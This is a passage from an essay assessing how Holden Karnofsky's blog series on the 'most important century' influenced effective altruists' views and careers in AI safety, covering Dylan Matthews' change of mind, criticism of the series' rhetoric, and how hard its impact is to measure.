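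80,000 Hours reasoned that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that people could still influence it before laws and norms were settled. It did not cite the series. One member of the movement replied that 80,000 Hours should have set up a separate organisation for AI, because nothing else could easily replace a trusted source of advice on many causes. She added that if transformative AI is five years away, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics need to do their best work now, whether or not they believe that timeline. 80,000 Hours answered that its website didn't reflect how urgent it thought AI was, and that work on those other dangers still counted if it helped the transition to AGI go well.

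### Why Dylan Matthews changed his mind

Matthews left the 2015 conference worried that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people, and he said so in an article for Vox. He now thinks it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

He was sceptical partly because so few people took the danger seriously. If AI mattered that much, he reasoned, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but an AI that could outsmart a person seemed different in kind.

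One post in Karnofsky's series answers the first objection by arguing against waiting for an expert consensus. Matthews came to hold much the same view, but he credits events. Deep learning succeeded far beyond what most computer scientists had expected, and businesses proved poor at preparing for rapid change. Three people he met at the conference went on to shape the technology he had doubted. Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell is responsible for the personality of its model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, a leading AI safety organisation.

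He was also impressed by forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made predictions about AI in 2025 that proved very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion.

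He never mentions Karnofsky's essays, although he works for Coefficient Giving and could easily have read them. This is only one person's account of changing his mind, but it fits the timing of the grants. Visible progress in AI seems to have persuaded sceptics whom written arguments had not. Writing may still have helped by putting predictions on record early, since he gives people credit for having made theirs before the progress came.

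Matthews hasn't accepted the whole thesis either. He is still extremely sceptical of predictions of 30% growth and doesn't think it is the most likely outcome, though in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright.

### The charge that the series sells excitement

Some critics inside the movement think the series persuaded people for the wrong reasons. Karnofsky repeatedly calls his claims "wild" and "wacky", which the critics compare to a salesman admitting at the start that his offer will sound crazy, so that listeners feel narrow-minded if they object. They also think the series flatters young idealists by inviting them into a small group who have seen what most clever people missed. Vivid details such as digital people and galactic settlement can also make a scenario feel more believable, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

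Karnofsky's remarks to 80,000 Hours give the charge some support, because they present his subject as a taste that only devotees acquire, which might well appeal to an ambitious newcomer. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he calls it "avant-garde effective altruism" and compares it to jazz. He says newcomers enjoy Louis Armstrong, while devoted fans end up loving music that sounds to everyone else like someone screeching into a horn.

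Karnofsky's defenders reply that he wrote blog posts for lay readers, never presented them as academic papers, and based them on technical reports that are public. They say he uses "wild" partly to admit that a claim is hard to believe, as well as to excite readers, and that he correctly accounts for added detail by multiplying his probabilities together. Critics answer that he gets credit for years of rigorous thought while readers excuse his loose passages as mere blogging.

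The criticism is fair to how some people read the series, and it gives newcomers a good reason to read the reports and the critics too. But it doesn't show that any premise is false, and Karnofsky's style isn't the main source of people's enthusiasm for AI safety. Adam Kaufman, who now works at Redwood Research, joined a reading group at Harvard, thought its members were extremely cool, and made most of his close friends there. Far more people in the 2023 survey named groups like that than named Cold Takes.

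### How much influence anyone can show

The best evidence of the essays' influence is the handful of careers they affected. That is a small share of the field, but writing them may still have been a good use of one person's time. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy attributes most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to people who worked behind the scenes for years, and says that writing about AI risk had influenced many of them long before. The series could have a similar delayed effect, which a survey in 2023 would have been too early to detect.

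It is harder to say what those people would have done otherwise. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to advanced language models, but doubts that it would have grown nearly as much without organised efforts to recruit and train people. 80,000 Hours makes such efforts itself and relies partly on the funder's survey, so it is not a neutral source. A reader whom Karnofsky persuaded in 2021 might well have been persuaded by ChatGPT a year or two later. In that case, the essays persuaded the reader sooner, when few people worked on AI safety and each new person made more difference.
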